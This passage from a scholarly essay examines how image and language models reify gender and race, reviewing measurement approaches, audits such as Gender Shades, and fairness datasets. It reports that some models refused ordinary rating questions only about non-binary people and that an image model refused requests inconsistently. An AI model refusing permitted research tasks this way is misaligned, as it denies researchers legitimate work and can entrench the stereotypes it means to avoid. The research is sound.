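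The experiments partly support the sceptic. Ancestry tests did not change the average person's beliefs about race, and stereotypical errors had no measurable effect on beliefs about women. In the 1990s, some scholars made the opposite prediction, that people who played characters of another gender online would come to see identity as fluid. But the sociologist Lori Kendall studied one such community and found, as Santo recounts, that many members still believed in a fixed, essential identity. Beliefs about gender seem hard for any single technology to change.

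Critics can reply that software may maintain a belief without increasing it. If people see hundreds of gender labels a week on forms, products and screens, one more will have no detectable effect, although all of them together might. To test this, researchers would have to remove labels instead of adding them. For instance, they could randomly assign users of a photo app to a version with or without gender tags for a year, then compare the users' beliefs about whether gender is natural, fixed and visible. Until someone does this, the critics' reply is a reasonable hypothesis without direct evidence.

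The comparison with a mirror also fails for institutions, because a classifier that controls access affects the people it classifies even if its standards are exactly those of the society that built it. South African officials mostly shared the racial beliefs of the White public, and their labels still determined where Sandra Laing could live. The sceptic's argument weakens the claim that software makes observers more essentialist, but it hardly weakens the claim about institutions.

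## Measuring reification in image and language models

Researchers usually look for reification in the software, because testing a program thousands of times is easier than following its users for a year. Katzman and colleagues group the quantitative tests used on image taggers into five approaches, and give an example of how each could reveal reification. All five examine a system's vocabulary, training data, outputs or internal representations, rather than people's beliefs. They can therefore support premise 2, that classifiers treat social groups as given, exclusive and visible, but not premise 3, that people come to believe this or institutions act on it.

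### Five tests of an image tagger

In the incidence-based approach, researchers look for tags or pictures they have judged problematic in advance. For reification, the example is a tagger whose vocabulary includes names of races. Anyone with the tag list can check for these without running the software. Finding them suggests that the developers thought race was worth recording and expected it to be visible in a picture, but doesn't show how often the tagger applies these tags, or to whom. The search also depends on the researchers' own list of problematic words, which Katzman and colleagues think nobody could complete. A vocabulary with no names of races might still include "dreadlocks" and "turban", which a user could search for as substitutes.

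The distribution-based approach compares how often a system applies tags to different kinds of picture. Under this approach, a system shows reification if it gives people with long hair and people with short hair different proportions of gender tags. Such a difference could reveal a convention that the system relies on, but it can also arise because the groups contain different proportions of women. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of people with long hair, including 900 women, and 1,000 of people with short hair, including 250 women. A program that copied each person's own description would tag 90 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second as women, without using hair. A fairer test compares people of the same gender. IBM's classifier, for example, was less accurate for dark-skinned women with short hair than for those with long hair. The number of women in each group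 can't explain that gap, although other differences between the women might.

A high score can be a warning sign of reification, although the performance-based approach normally treats it as good because it assumes a system should work equally well for everyone. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a system that appears to tag gender perfectly, which they consider impossible. They don't say whether 99 per cent would also be suspicious. A perfect score is mainly evidence about the ground truth, because a two-label classifier can't match the self-identified labels of non-binary people. A low score doesn't rule out reification either, since a classifier that is wrong about 40 per cent of people still assigns everyone a gender based on their appearance.

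In the perturbation-based approach, a researcher changes one aspect of a picture and checks whether the tags change. Researchers have done this by photographing people in wigs and by generating faces with different characteristics. If only the wig differs between two photographs and the tag changes from "man" to "woman", the wig caused the change. Comparing photographs of different people can't establish this. Pairs of generated faces are less conclusive than wig photographs, because a program that lengthens the hair may also soften the jaw.

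Deciding what result would count in a system's favour is harder. Katzman and colleagues treat a change of tag as the sign of reification, because it reveals a link between gender and appearance. But a tag that stayed the same through every change of hair, make-up and clothes might mean that the system relies on bone structure, which would suggest that gender is a fixed fact about the body. A program that assigns gender from photographs can't really pass this test, but the result can still distinguish a system that depends on gender expression from one that depends on anatomy.

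In the internals-based approach, researchers examine the numbers a network computes between receiving a picture and returning a tag. They can train a small second program, called a probe, to predict gender from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes gender, even if its developers never intended it to apply gender tags. Katzman and colleagues take this to suggest that the system is using gender inappropriately when it chooses other tags. The probe's success alone doesn't establish that, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output.

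A positive result is also hard to avoid when probing a network for gender. Meister and colleagues found traces of gender in the objects, backgrounds and even the average colour of ordinary photographs, so a probe can detect gender information in almost any network that represents pictures well. A researcher who trains the probe on the labels "male" and "female" will get a binary answer however the network represents people.

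Three imaginary systems show how much the test results can vary. The first is a face classifier with the labels "woman" and "man". The second is album software that labels pictures of users with the gender they entered in their profiles. The third is an object tagger that has no words for gender.

| Sign of reification | Face classifier | Album software | Object tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender tags exist | Yes | Yes | No |
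| Gender tags vary with hair length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender tags seem perfect | Possibly | Yes | No |
| A change of appearance changes the gender tag | Yes | No | No |
| The network encodes gender although it has no gender tags | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably |

The album software shows three signs of reification although it never infers gender from appearance, so counting signs would be a poor way to compare systems. In this example, a test using a wig is the best way to distinguish the classifier from the album software. Katzman and colleagues recommend using several approaches together and stating which harm each is meant to detect, since every approach can also measure stereotyping, demeaning or erasure.

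### Captions with an open vocabulary

An image captioner writes a sentence instead of choosing tags from a list, so it can describe a person without naming a group. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) adapts an earlier version of the Katzman taxonomy to captioners. Wang and colleagues define reification more narrowly, as presenting the link between visual characteristics and a social group as natural when it depends on history and culture. They tested VinVL, then a leading captioner, on 17,360 pictures from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures with their published descriptions.

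Their method uses up to four descriptions of each picture: human-written labels, human-written captions, labels from the captioner's vision component, and the caption it generates. Comparing them helps locate the source of a problem. For example, if the vision component detects a person whom the generated caption leaves out, the fault must lie in the language component or in the human-written training captions.

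Wang and colleagues present results for stereotyping and demeaning, but leave their measures of reification to an online supplement because they resemble earlier tests of image taggers. The main results therefore don't establish how often captions reify gender or race, though they do show how uncertain such counts can be. In 65 per cent of the COCO captions, the method found at least one word that might reflect a stereotype because the picture didn't seem to support it. The researchers call this figure an upper bound because the method also counted words like "street" as too specific when annotators had written "road".

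After controlling for the size and position of objects, the team found that VinVL mentioned ties less often when annotators had labelled the largest person in the picture female. This result bears on reification as well as stereotyping because it concerns salience, meaning which details of a picture a system mentions. A researcher could apply the same method to group labels by counting how often captions use "woman" or "man" where "person" would do.

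Such a count needs a list of words for groups, and WordNet, the dictionary database the team used, lacks "non-binary" and "genderqueer". The team relied on annotators' binary impressions of gender for the people in the pictures. They acknowledge that doing so may have mislabelled or erased some people, which they regard as a harm in itself.

An open vocabulary also makes the incidence-based test nearly useless. A modern language model can produce the name of almost any group, so having the word "Asian" in its vocabulary doesn't distinguish it from other models. Researchers have to measure how often the model uses such words and in response to which prompts.

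### Faces altered to fit a label

A researcher can reverse the perturbation test with an image generator by changing the label and observing how the face changes. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh did this with 1,002 computer-generated faces in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026). They asked OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make each person look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and also gay or straight, for eight requests per face. The instructions ruled out flags, symbols and extra people because the models had added rainbow pins and romantic partners in a pilot study.

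The researchers allowed five tries for each request. Google's model produced a picture for all but 5 of 8,016 requests, while OpenAI's refused about 24 per cent. OpenAI's model refused requests for "gay" more often than for "straight", and for Asian and Hispanic identities more often than for Black and White ones. It sometimes refused a request and then complied with an identical one.

Datta and colleagues next trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers reached 83 to 84 per cent accuracy on Google's pictures and 87 to 88 per cent on OpenAI's. When both sets of pictures came from the same kind of request, accuracy was 50 to 53 per cent, about the same as guessing. Accuracy reached 99.8 per cent in telling Hispanic pictures from White ones. Hair contributed almost half of the evidence a classifier used on female-looking faces and about a quarter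 on male-looking ones.

Yet both models consistently refused to label a person in a picture as gay or straight, typically explaining that orientation can't be determined from appearance. When the researchers showed them two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, they refused more than nine times out of ten. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models decline to infer orientation but reify it when they generate pictures.

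The classifiers succeed partly because of what the models were asked to do. To make a face look Hispanic, a model has to change something, and if it makes similar changes each time, a classifier will detect them. The 99.8 per cent figure shows that the models follow consistent visual conventions, not that they represent these groups as natural kinds. A human illustrator given the same instructions would also have to use some convention. The assumption that gay people look a certain way came from the researchers' prompt, but a model that complies still gives the user a picture that seems to confirm it, whereas a refusal with an explanation contradicts it.

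Criminality is a clearer case, because courts determine who has a criminal record and the only typical appearance a model can reproduce is a stereotype. Both models generated images for more than 97 per cent of requests to show a person with or without a criminal record. Classifiers told the two groups of images apart with average accuracies of 71 to 87 per cent, depending on the model and the wording.

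The researchers also gave the altered faces back to the models and asked for a short character sketch, without mentioning the original request. Across more than 28,000 sketches, jobs in fashion and theatre were more common for faces altered to look gay, and soccer was more common for those altered to look straight. The sketch prompt did not mention race, but characters often received surnames such as Chen and Park when the original request was for an Asian face, and Torres and Ramirez when it was for a Hispanic one. A surname can therefore convey a racial category without the text naming it.

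### Neutral answers to ambiguous pictures

Vision-language models often avoid gendered words when a picture doesn't show a person's gender. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested whether models stay neutral when asked to guess. They generated pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, generally 60 for each, and a person checked that none had visible signs of gender. They then asked four openly available models to describe what the worker was doing, and separately asked for a one-word answer to the question "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

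These are the results for two of the models and five of the occupations:

| Occupation | Women among US workers | Qwen2-VL: descriptions that give a gender | Qwen2-VL: forced answer "male" | LLaVA: descriptions that give a gender | LLaVA: forced answer "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 7.7% | 0% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 0% | 85% | 45% | 88% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 0% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
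| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 0% | 88% | 35% | 97% |
| Make-up artist | 98.0% | 0% | 12% | 8% | 40% |

Qwen2-VL never mentioned these workers' gender unprompted, but labelled 88 per cent of the hairdressers male when it had to choose. Women make up 92 per cent of hairdressers in the workforce, so its answers didn't simply follow the workforce. It produced one written explanation saying that people associate flower shops with women and that the job isn't specific to a gender, but its answer was still "male".

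The researchers also looked inside the models. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and computes a long list of numbers for each. The team converted these numbers into the form that the model uses for words, and found the 20 closest matches in a list of male and female terms such as "father" and "girl". The score for a patch is

(female terms − male terms) / 20

so 14 female terms and 6 male ones give a score of 0.4. The score for a picture is the average over the 5 per cent of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

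For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers of the network and then fell sharply, in several cases becoming male by the end. The scores also reflected conventions about colour. Nurses' female scores were more than twice as high in pink scrubs as in blue, and a pink hat roughly halved the male score for construction workers. A version of Qwen2-VL that had not been trained to follow instructions showed similar patterns, so the associations probably came from the original training data.

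This is better evidence than an ordinary probe provides, because the researchers also intervened and showed that the gender information affected the model's output. When they removed a gender-related component from the middle layers, the model answered "female" less often, and when they added a female component, a "male" answer changed to "female".

It is less clear how far the experiment demonstrates reification. The forced question required the models to guess one of two genders, and the list of terms contained only male and female words, so neither could show whether the models represent gender in any other way. Linking flower shops with women is also closer to stereotyping than to treating gender as natural. The results do show that a neutral description is weak evidence that a model has stopped sorting people by gender.

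### Gender in physical descriptions

Some researchers and designers recommend that systems describe visible features, such as short hair, instead of guessing a person's gender. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) examines whether such language is neutral, using 316 descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", from language models, novels and volunteers. The 304 participants, all in the United States, rated from 1 to 7 how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has the feature. Each participant rated a given description for only one gender, which discouraged direct comparisons between genders.

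Fifty-three per cent of the descriptions were significantly more strongly associated with one gender than with the others. Chance can't explain this, since a test with a 5 per cent error rate would wrongly flag only about 16 of 316 neutral descriptions. Participants agreed most about women and least about non-binary people.

The percentage depends on which descriptions the researchers chose. Among descriptions from volunteers, a high rating for women usually went with a low rating for men (correlation −0.61). Among descriptions from novels, the two ratings tended to rise together (correlation 0.27). The volunteers had written their descriptions just after rating how much people in pictures looked like a woman, a man or a non-binary person, which may have directed their attention to features that people associate with gender.

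This study comes closer to measuring what people think than the five approaches do, but it measures associations rather than beliefs about what gender is. A participant can know that people associate chiselled jawlines with men without thinking that gender is natural or fixed. Participants also saw each phrase alone, whereas a caption might give them other evidence.

Wan and colleagues put the same questions to 16 language models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average correlation with the human ratings, at 0.67, and the lowest was 0.17. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and several open instruction-tuned models sometimes returned an objection to the question instead of a rating of the description, mostly when the question concerned non-binary people. One objection was that non-binary people "can have any eye shape, just like anyone else".

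That objection is correct, but it applies equally to women and men. Raising it only about non-binary people implies that women and men have a typical look. Wan and colleagues suspect that safety training has made the models oversensitive to questions about a minority. If so, an attempt to avoid stereotyping non-binary people leaves the conventional gender binary in place.

### Whether open-ended answers loosen the categories

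Commercial models handle some traits differently from others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a gender for every photograph in Elobaid's test, which permitted only two answers, while the related image model refused to infer sexual orientation. This difference suggests that developers' safeguards reflect an assumption that a face can reveal gender but not sexual orientation. The experiments with altered faces show that refusals also vary with the wording and the model, and a company can change them with its next release.

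Unlike two-label classifiers, open-ended answers can avoid expressing some of the beliefs involved in reification. A sentence such as "a person with short hair is arranging flowers" leaves gender out, so it doesn't imply that gender is worth recording or put the person in a category with sharp boundaries. It also describes how someone looks in one picture without suggesting that this is permanent.

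The belief that gender is visible is more persistent, because readers may infer "woman" or "man" from the description. But they can remain unsure, or reconsider after learning more about the person. The description therefore supports the belief less than a label does, even if both lead to the same guess.

Open-ended answers can also draw more attention to some groups than others. Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, asked five open models to guess the occupations of people in 420 face pictures and explain their choices. The explanations often mentioned "African American", "turban" or "hijab", but rarely named comparable markers of other groups. One model cited a smile as evidence both that a man was an engineer and that a woman was a homemaker. Gender may have influenced these guesses even though the explanations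 mentioned only the smile, so a search for group words could miss some uses of the categories. The sample was small, with 30 faces for each combination of race and gender.

Whether hidden categories matter depends on how reification does harm. Users can't pick up a belief from an internal score they never see, but they may pick it up from the surnames and jobs that a model gives to faces. An institution that wants labels can require a model to answer "male" or "female", and a model that had described everyone neutrally will then sort people into two groups.

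## Labels for fairness testing

Researchers who test software for discrimination also need labels. To show that a lender's program rejects more Black applicants than White ones, they need a record of which applicants are Black. If recording race reifies it, the test adds to the problem critics complain about, but without the test nobody can prove the discrimination.

*Racial categories in machine learning* describes the same dilemma for people who design systems. A program that ignores race but learns from an unequal society will distribute jobs and loans unequally, which helps keep racial groups apart. A program that uses racial labels to correct the inequality treats race as a property of each person. Mathematical definitions of fairness don't remove the choice. One common definition, demographic parity, requires favourable decisions to be equally frequent in both groups:

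P(favourable decision | group 1) = P(favourable decision | group 2)

Testing a program for fairness between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. Its results can still differ by race when race is not an input, because other inputs correlate with race. COMPAS, a program that scored Florida defendants on their risk of reoffending, did not use race. Journalists needed the sheriff's office's records of each defendant's race to show that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants.

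Benthall and Haynes argue from history that even well-meant racial labels reify race. US civil rights law adopted the categories that segregation had used, and the census then collected racial statistics partly to enforce that law. But segregation also continued in practice, so this history can't show that the statistics preserved the categories. The harm of ignoring race is easier to establish, since an applicant wrongly refused a loan is worse off whatever anyone believes about race.

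### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling in 2017. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The labels for skin type followed the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". These were the error rates:

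| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these rates as the share of a classifier's "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. But its figures agree with one another only if the rates are the share of each group that the classifier mislabelled, so the paper seems to have swapped the names of two standard measures. This does not affect the main result. Darker women made up 21 per cent of the legislators but between 61 and 72 per cent of the errors.

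Buolamwini and Gebru separately analysed the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality, to check whether poor photographs from some countries could explain the gap. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled about 37 of the 154 darker women in this set and none of the other 283 legislators.

*Gender Shades* used skin type instead of race partly because skin colour varies widely among people who identify as Black. A test set in which all the Black people were light-skinned could look racially balanced and still miss errors on darker skin. The paper also describes racial labels as too unstable. Skin type suited the technical question too, because manufacturers have often calibrated cameras for lighter skin.

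Buolamwini and Gebru used binary gender labels because the products they tested did, though they called this view of gender reductionist. They assigned the labels themselves, using names, titles such as "Ms" and the portraits, and defined them as perceived gender. But people partly choose their own titles, so the labels mixed perception with public self-description.

The audit tested the products on the task they were sold to do, which was to tell men from women. A company that sells such software can't excuse its errors on darker-skinned women by saying that gender is more complicated than a binary. The researchers could therefore use the binary to expose a failure without believing in it, and the companies later improved their accuracy on darker-skinned women.

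But the same standard hid other failures. If any of the legislators were non-binary, the audit counted a "male" or "female" label for them as correct whenever it matched the researchers' impression. It also implied that a better product would correctly sort every face into one of two genders, which supports the belief that gender is visible. Race also remained in the sample's design. In the sample, 86 per cent of the African legislators had darker skin and 97 per cent of the European legislators had lighter skin, so the comparison by skin type was largely a comparison between continents.

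### Finding segregated groups in the data

Benthall and Haynes propose a way to correct racial inequality without racial labels. Segregation sorts people by appearance, class and ancestry, so a program should be able to find the resulting groups by looking at who lives near whom. The usual measures of segregation can't do this, because they start from a count of Black and White residents in each area. The proposed procedure has five steps:

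1. Record features of each person that bear on race, such as skin colour, income and national origin, as 1 (present) or 0 (absent).
2. Add up the features of everyone in each neighbourhood and put the totals on a common scale.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods.
4. Use those weights to give each person a score, and split people into two groups at a chosen cut-off.
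5. Use these groups in place of racial groups when correcting a program's decisions.

Take a hypothetical town with four neighbourhoods of equal size:

| Neighbourhood | Darker skin | Low income | Parent born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| South | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| East | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| West | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The neighbourhoods differ most in skin colour and next most in income, and the two vary together. The first principal component gives

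score = 0.8 × (darker skin) + 0.6 × (low income) + 0 × (parent born abroad)

A poor person with darker skin scores 1.4, a better-off person with darker skin 0.8, a poor person with lighter skin 0.6, and a better-off person with lighter skin 0. With a cut-off of 0.7, the procedure puts everyone with darker skin in one group, although nobody programmed it to divide people by skin colour. With a cut-off of 1, the group excludes better-off people with darker skin, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it also includes poor people with lighter skin. The procedure finds the main direction of segregation, but a person has to choose the cut-off.

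The procedure has a more serious weakness in a second town, where half the people in every neighbourhood have darker skin and only income differs between neighbourhoods. There it separates poor people from better-off people. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of applicants with lighter skin and 40 per cent of those with darker skin, whatever their income. If skin colour and income are unrelated among applicants, both of the procedure's groups have a 60 per cent approval rate, so the lender would pass the test while discriminating by colour.

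Benthall and Haynes also describe a version for social networks, which adds up the features of each pair of friends instead of each neighbourhood. This version can overlook small minorities. Suppose everyone has the same number of friends, and 10 per cent of people belong to a minority whose members befriend only each other. The sum for minority membership is 2 for a tenth of the pairs and 0 for the rest, a variance of 0.36. If half the population has another feature that plays no part in friendship, the sum for that feature has a variance of 0.5. The procedure would then give priority to that feature over minority membership, even though only minority membership affects who befriends whom.

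The idea still has advantages over a fixed list of races. The groups can change as a town changes, don't carry national categories into places where those make no sense, and may reveal discrimination that has no name yet. Of the four beliefs that reification strengthens, the procedure drops immutability. It keeps sharp borders because of the cut-off, and it may keep visibility, since Benthall and Haynes suggest deriving physical features from photographs. They had not built or tested the system. They propose comparing its groups with people's racial labels to check whether the groups match the ones that suffer racial discrimination, but this brings back the labels that the procedure was meant to avoid.

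### Using the categories provisionally

Another reply to the dilemma is that discrimination already uses these categories, so a test for discrimination must use them too. Suppose a landlord turns away callers who sound Black to him. He chooses his victims by his impression of them, so a researcher who wants to count them needs the category "taken to be Black", even if that category has no basis in biology.

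Hanna and colleagues accept comparisons between racial groups on this basis but object to how researchers often make them. Fairness research tends to reduce race to one variable with a few values and to treat the groups as interchangeable, as if anti-Black discrimination worked like any other kind. Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to explain which categories they chose and how they measured them. Benthall and Haynes similarly recommend storing every racial label with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. For example, recording that the arresting officer labeled someone Black makes the label harder to mistake for a fact of nature.

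This defence covers only labels that match the way the discrimination works, and researchers seldom checked for that match. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers about fairness and race from the first three years of the field's main conference, 2018 to 2020. Of these, 24 had no formal racial categories and 12 left them abstract, as "group A" and "group B" or the like. The remaining 24 used 14 different lists:

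| Categories | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and White | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White and non-White | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

(The numbers add up to more than 24 because some papers used several lists.) No paper used the exact categories of the US census. Only 9 of the 24 gave a reason for their choice, and some of those reasons had little to do with discrimination. One team used "White" and "not White" because some of the algorithms it was comparing could handle only two groups. Only three papers explained what they did with multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other", and one left them out.

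The choice of racial categories can decide the result of a fairness test. Suppose a lender approves 65 per cent of White applicants, 50 per cent of Black applicants and 80 per cent of Asian applicants, and its non-White applicants are half Black and half Asian. If the test compares White with non-White applicants, the approval rate is 65 per cent in both groups and the lender passes. Abdu and colleagues warn that a company could choose its categories to produce such a result.

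Their count is limited because one researcher did all the coding, and some papers may have explained their categories in supplements that she did not examine. The conference has also become more self-critical since 2020. The findings still weaken the claim that fairness research uses racial categories provisionally, since a researcher who regards a category as provisional would normally explain why it suits the case.

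### Self-identified, skin-tone and perceived labels

Newer datasets differ in who assigns the labels and what the labels describe. Each kind suits a different test:

| Label | What it can test | Beliefs it still supports |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified | Whether a system works equally well for people who describe themselves differently | The groups are worth recording; with a short list of options, their borders are sharp |
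| Skin tone | Whether results vary with one visible feature | Skin colour is worth recording; if readers treat it as race, race is visible |
| Perceived | Whether a system treats people differently according to how they look to others | Membership is visible; usually, the borders are sharp |

Perceived labels are sometimes a better choice than self-identified ones. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), a study of how people label skin colour, points out that perceived labels can also describe computer-generated people, who can't identify themselves. Researchers who study racial profiling by camera also need to know how people look to an observer.

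Meta's Casual Conversations is an early dataset with self-identified labels. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) describes its 3,011 participants, who each appeared in about fifteen short videos and gave their own age and gender. The developers left out ethnicity because a person's apparent ethnicity may differ from their actual one, although they could have asked participants for it, as they did for gender. Annotators instead labelled skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which the developers used because it was common, even though they cited researchers who had called it unreliable.

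Other researchers soon used these skin-tone labels to test speech recognition. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) compared how well software transcribed speakers with different skin tones. The researchers acknowledged that skin tone might matter less for speech than for images. They used the labels because skin tone probably correlates with other characteristics that affect transcription, such as accent, which gave skin tone much the same role as a racial category.

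Sony's FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark) relies much more on what people say about themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and areas. The researchers asked for pronouns instead of gender, because pronouns are more public and less sensitive, and for ancestry instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries. Participants could choose several ancestries or write their own answers. They gave their pronouns separately for each picture, so the dataset allows for change, but gave their ancestry only once.

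These labels let the team look for gaps in accuracy and their causes. Three face verification programs, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she". The researchers traced this to greater variety in those people's hairstyles. A developer can therefore work on making the program more accurate when hairstyles change, without needing a theory of how women's faces differ from men's.

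Xiang and colleagues also found much larger gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of them. This suggests that neither can replace the other, but part of the increase is arithmetic. Dividing a group produces one part that scores at least as high as the whole group and another that scores at least as low, so the gap between the best and worst groups can't shrink.

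Self-identification at this standard is expensive. The pictures cost nearly $308,500, and checking, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, or roughly $74 per published picture, excluding staff time. Consent also doesn't guarantee honesty. The team removed 3,848 pictures that might have shown someone other than the submitter. Suppliers paid people from hard-to-recruit groups more, which gave people a reason to misrepresent themselves.

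### Labelling 200 million people automatically

Nobody could ask everyone in a web-scale collection how they identify. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the people in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web that developers have used to train image models. They wanted to know how much of the bias in such models comes from the training data.

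For gender, the team had three vision-language models label 3 million cropped pictures of people as female, male, mixed (showing people of different genders) or unclear. They selected 100,000 crops that the models had labelled the same way and trained a new classifier on most of them. For race, they first searched the captions for words associated with seven groups, such as names of countries, and kept only pictures that all three models placed in the same group. The two classifiers then labelled 199,931,986 people.

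The results required labels. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high in pictures with crime-related words in their captions as in the whole collection, and the share labelled Black was about one and a half times as high. The team also compared how often words such as "sailor" appeared with women and with men in the collection, and how strongly models trained on this or similar data linked the same words to each gender. A straight-line relationship between the two accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the models' gender bias. The corresponding test for race was inconclusive.

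Perceived labels suit this question well, because a model that learns from pictures and captions has no access to how the people in them identify. But almost none of the labels came from a human observer. The team also trained only on pictures where three models and a caption agreed. This selected people who look typical of their group, which may have taught the race classifier a narrower stereotype than human observers hold.

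The team checked the race classifier on 648 pictures, and the results are partly reassuring. The classifier's agreement with two human annotators averaged 0.638 on the kappa scale, close to the annotators' agreement with each other, which was 0.654. But the labels therefore reproduce a judgement on which people often differ, while the dataset gives each person pictured a single label.

Girrbach and colleagues warn that automatic labelling, including their own, risks "reifying transient human biases into a seemingly objective ground truth" for future systems. They acknowledge that their racial categories mix colour, region and culture, and that their gender labels contribute to the erasure of non-binary people. They release the labels and classifiers only to researchers who request them and agree not to use them for surveillance or profiling. More than half of the people are labelled "unclear"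 for race, so the classifier can at least leave race unassigned, unlike most of the older programs.

### Whether the word "perceived" changes anything

Researchers claim less when they call a label "perceived", but the word often has little effect on the rest of their work. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) explains that the gender labels in the face dataset UTKFaces are "apparent", meaning that the people pictured did not choose them, but the only options are still male and female. Girrbach and colleagues define their labels as perceived gender but then report that about 42 per cent of the detected figures "depict men". Sony's team made a similar slip with pronouns. When a model used gender-neutral labels more often for people who use "he", they concluded that it treated "male individuals" as the default.

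Researchers can also drop a method's qualifications when they borrow it from another team. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because racial labels were unstable. Yet Abdu and colleagues quote a later paper that cites earlier work, which they identify as *Gender Shades*, for using skin colour "as a surrogate for race membership".

These examples concern researchers' wording, and none of the papers tests whether the word "perceived" changes the conclusions readers draw. The word matters most when it changes how researchers record or use labels. If a label records perception, disagreement between observers is information, so a dataset should keep each observer's answer. Xiang and colleagues do this for the features that annotators labelled in FHIBE. An observer's impression is also no reason to refuse someone access to a service, and terms of use that forbid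 decisions about individuals guard against such refusals better than the word "perceived" can.

### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti would give the person in the picture the final say on their gender label. They model this on everyday life, where someone who uses the wrong pronoun for a stranger can accept a correction and apologise. Their program gives users five seconds to replace its guess.

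Its fixed list of labels undermines the principle. The program accepts only "man", "woman" and "non-binary", so if a user types "agender", it returns its original guess. Developers can add more labels, but people who reject gender labels altogether would still have no way to say so. Quaresmini and Zanotti set this case aside.

One objection is that people could lie about their gender, for example if a car park reserved spaces near the entrance for women. Quaresmini and Zanotti reply that nobody should use gender recognition to grant or refuse a service or benefit, so people would gain nothing by lying. This restriction would protect people more than the correction does, since it rules out uses such as Giggle's whether or not the software is accurate. It would still allow uses such as a clothing website that opens on the men's or women's section.

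For such uses, the website could ask users their gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti accept that their design makes gender recognition slower and less automatic, and they present this as choosing fairness over efficiency. That is a fair description if the alternative is an uncorrected guess. But asking is faster than their program, which has to analyse a face as well as wait for the user's answer. Asking also avoids the initial misgendering, which a correction can't undo.

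The work of correcting the program would fall mostly on people who are already misgendered. At the average error rates in the 2019 audit by Scheuerman and colleagues, about 2 in 100 cisgender users would have to correct it, compared with 13 in 100 trans women, 30 in 100 trans men and every non-binary user. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a survey in which 59 per cent of non-binary participants said they were misgendered daily, and concede that it may be unjust to give non-binary people this task too.

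Their best argument for guessing first is that consenting users could supply pictures with self-identified labels, which developers could use to improve and test the software. The five-second limit on corrections would distort those data. Suppose 100 non-binary people use the program while it can still predict only "man" or "woman", and 60 of them correct it in time. The records would show 60 non-binary people whom the program misclassified, but would wrongly list the other 40 as men and women whom it classified correctly. A developer could avoid this by recording a lack of response as "no answer".

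## Removing or banning gender and race labels

Developers who don't want to reify gender or race can delete the labels. Katzman and colleagues call this the most obvious remedy for an image tagger. A tagger that lacks the words "woman" and "Asian" doesn't define who belongs to either group. Its tags also don't help anyone find members of those groups to harass.

Preventing erasure requires the software to keep a tag for the group and apply it correctly. Katzman and colleagues imagine a picture of suffragists marching, tagged "people", "walking" and "street". All three tags are accurate, but they leave out the injustice that the women were marching against.

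In this example, "suffragists" would explain the march better than "women", and the software could take the word from a caption or a banner in the picture instead of guessing anyone's gender from her face. The conflict is harder to avoid when a user is looking for members of a group. A teacher who searches an archive for pictures of female engineers will find nothing unless the pictures have captions or gender tags, and a search by tag will return the engineers whom the software took for women.

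Deleting the names of objects can also erase a group, as when a tagger recognises Christian objects but has no tag for a menorah. Removing whole pictures carries a similar risk, and a platform needs another classifier to detect which pictures to remove. When Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer communities.

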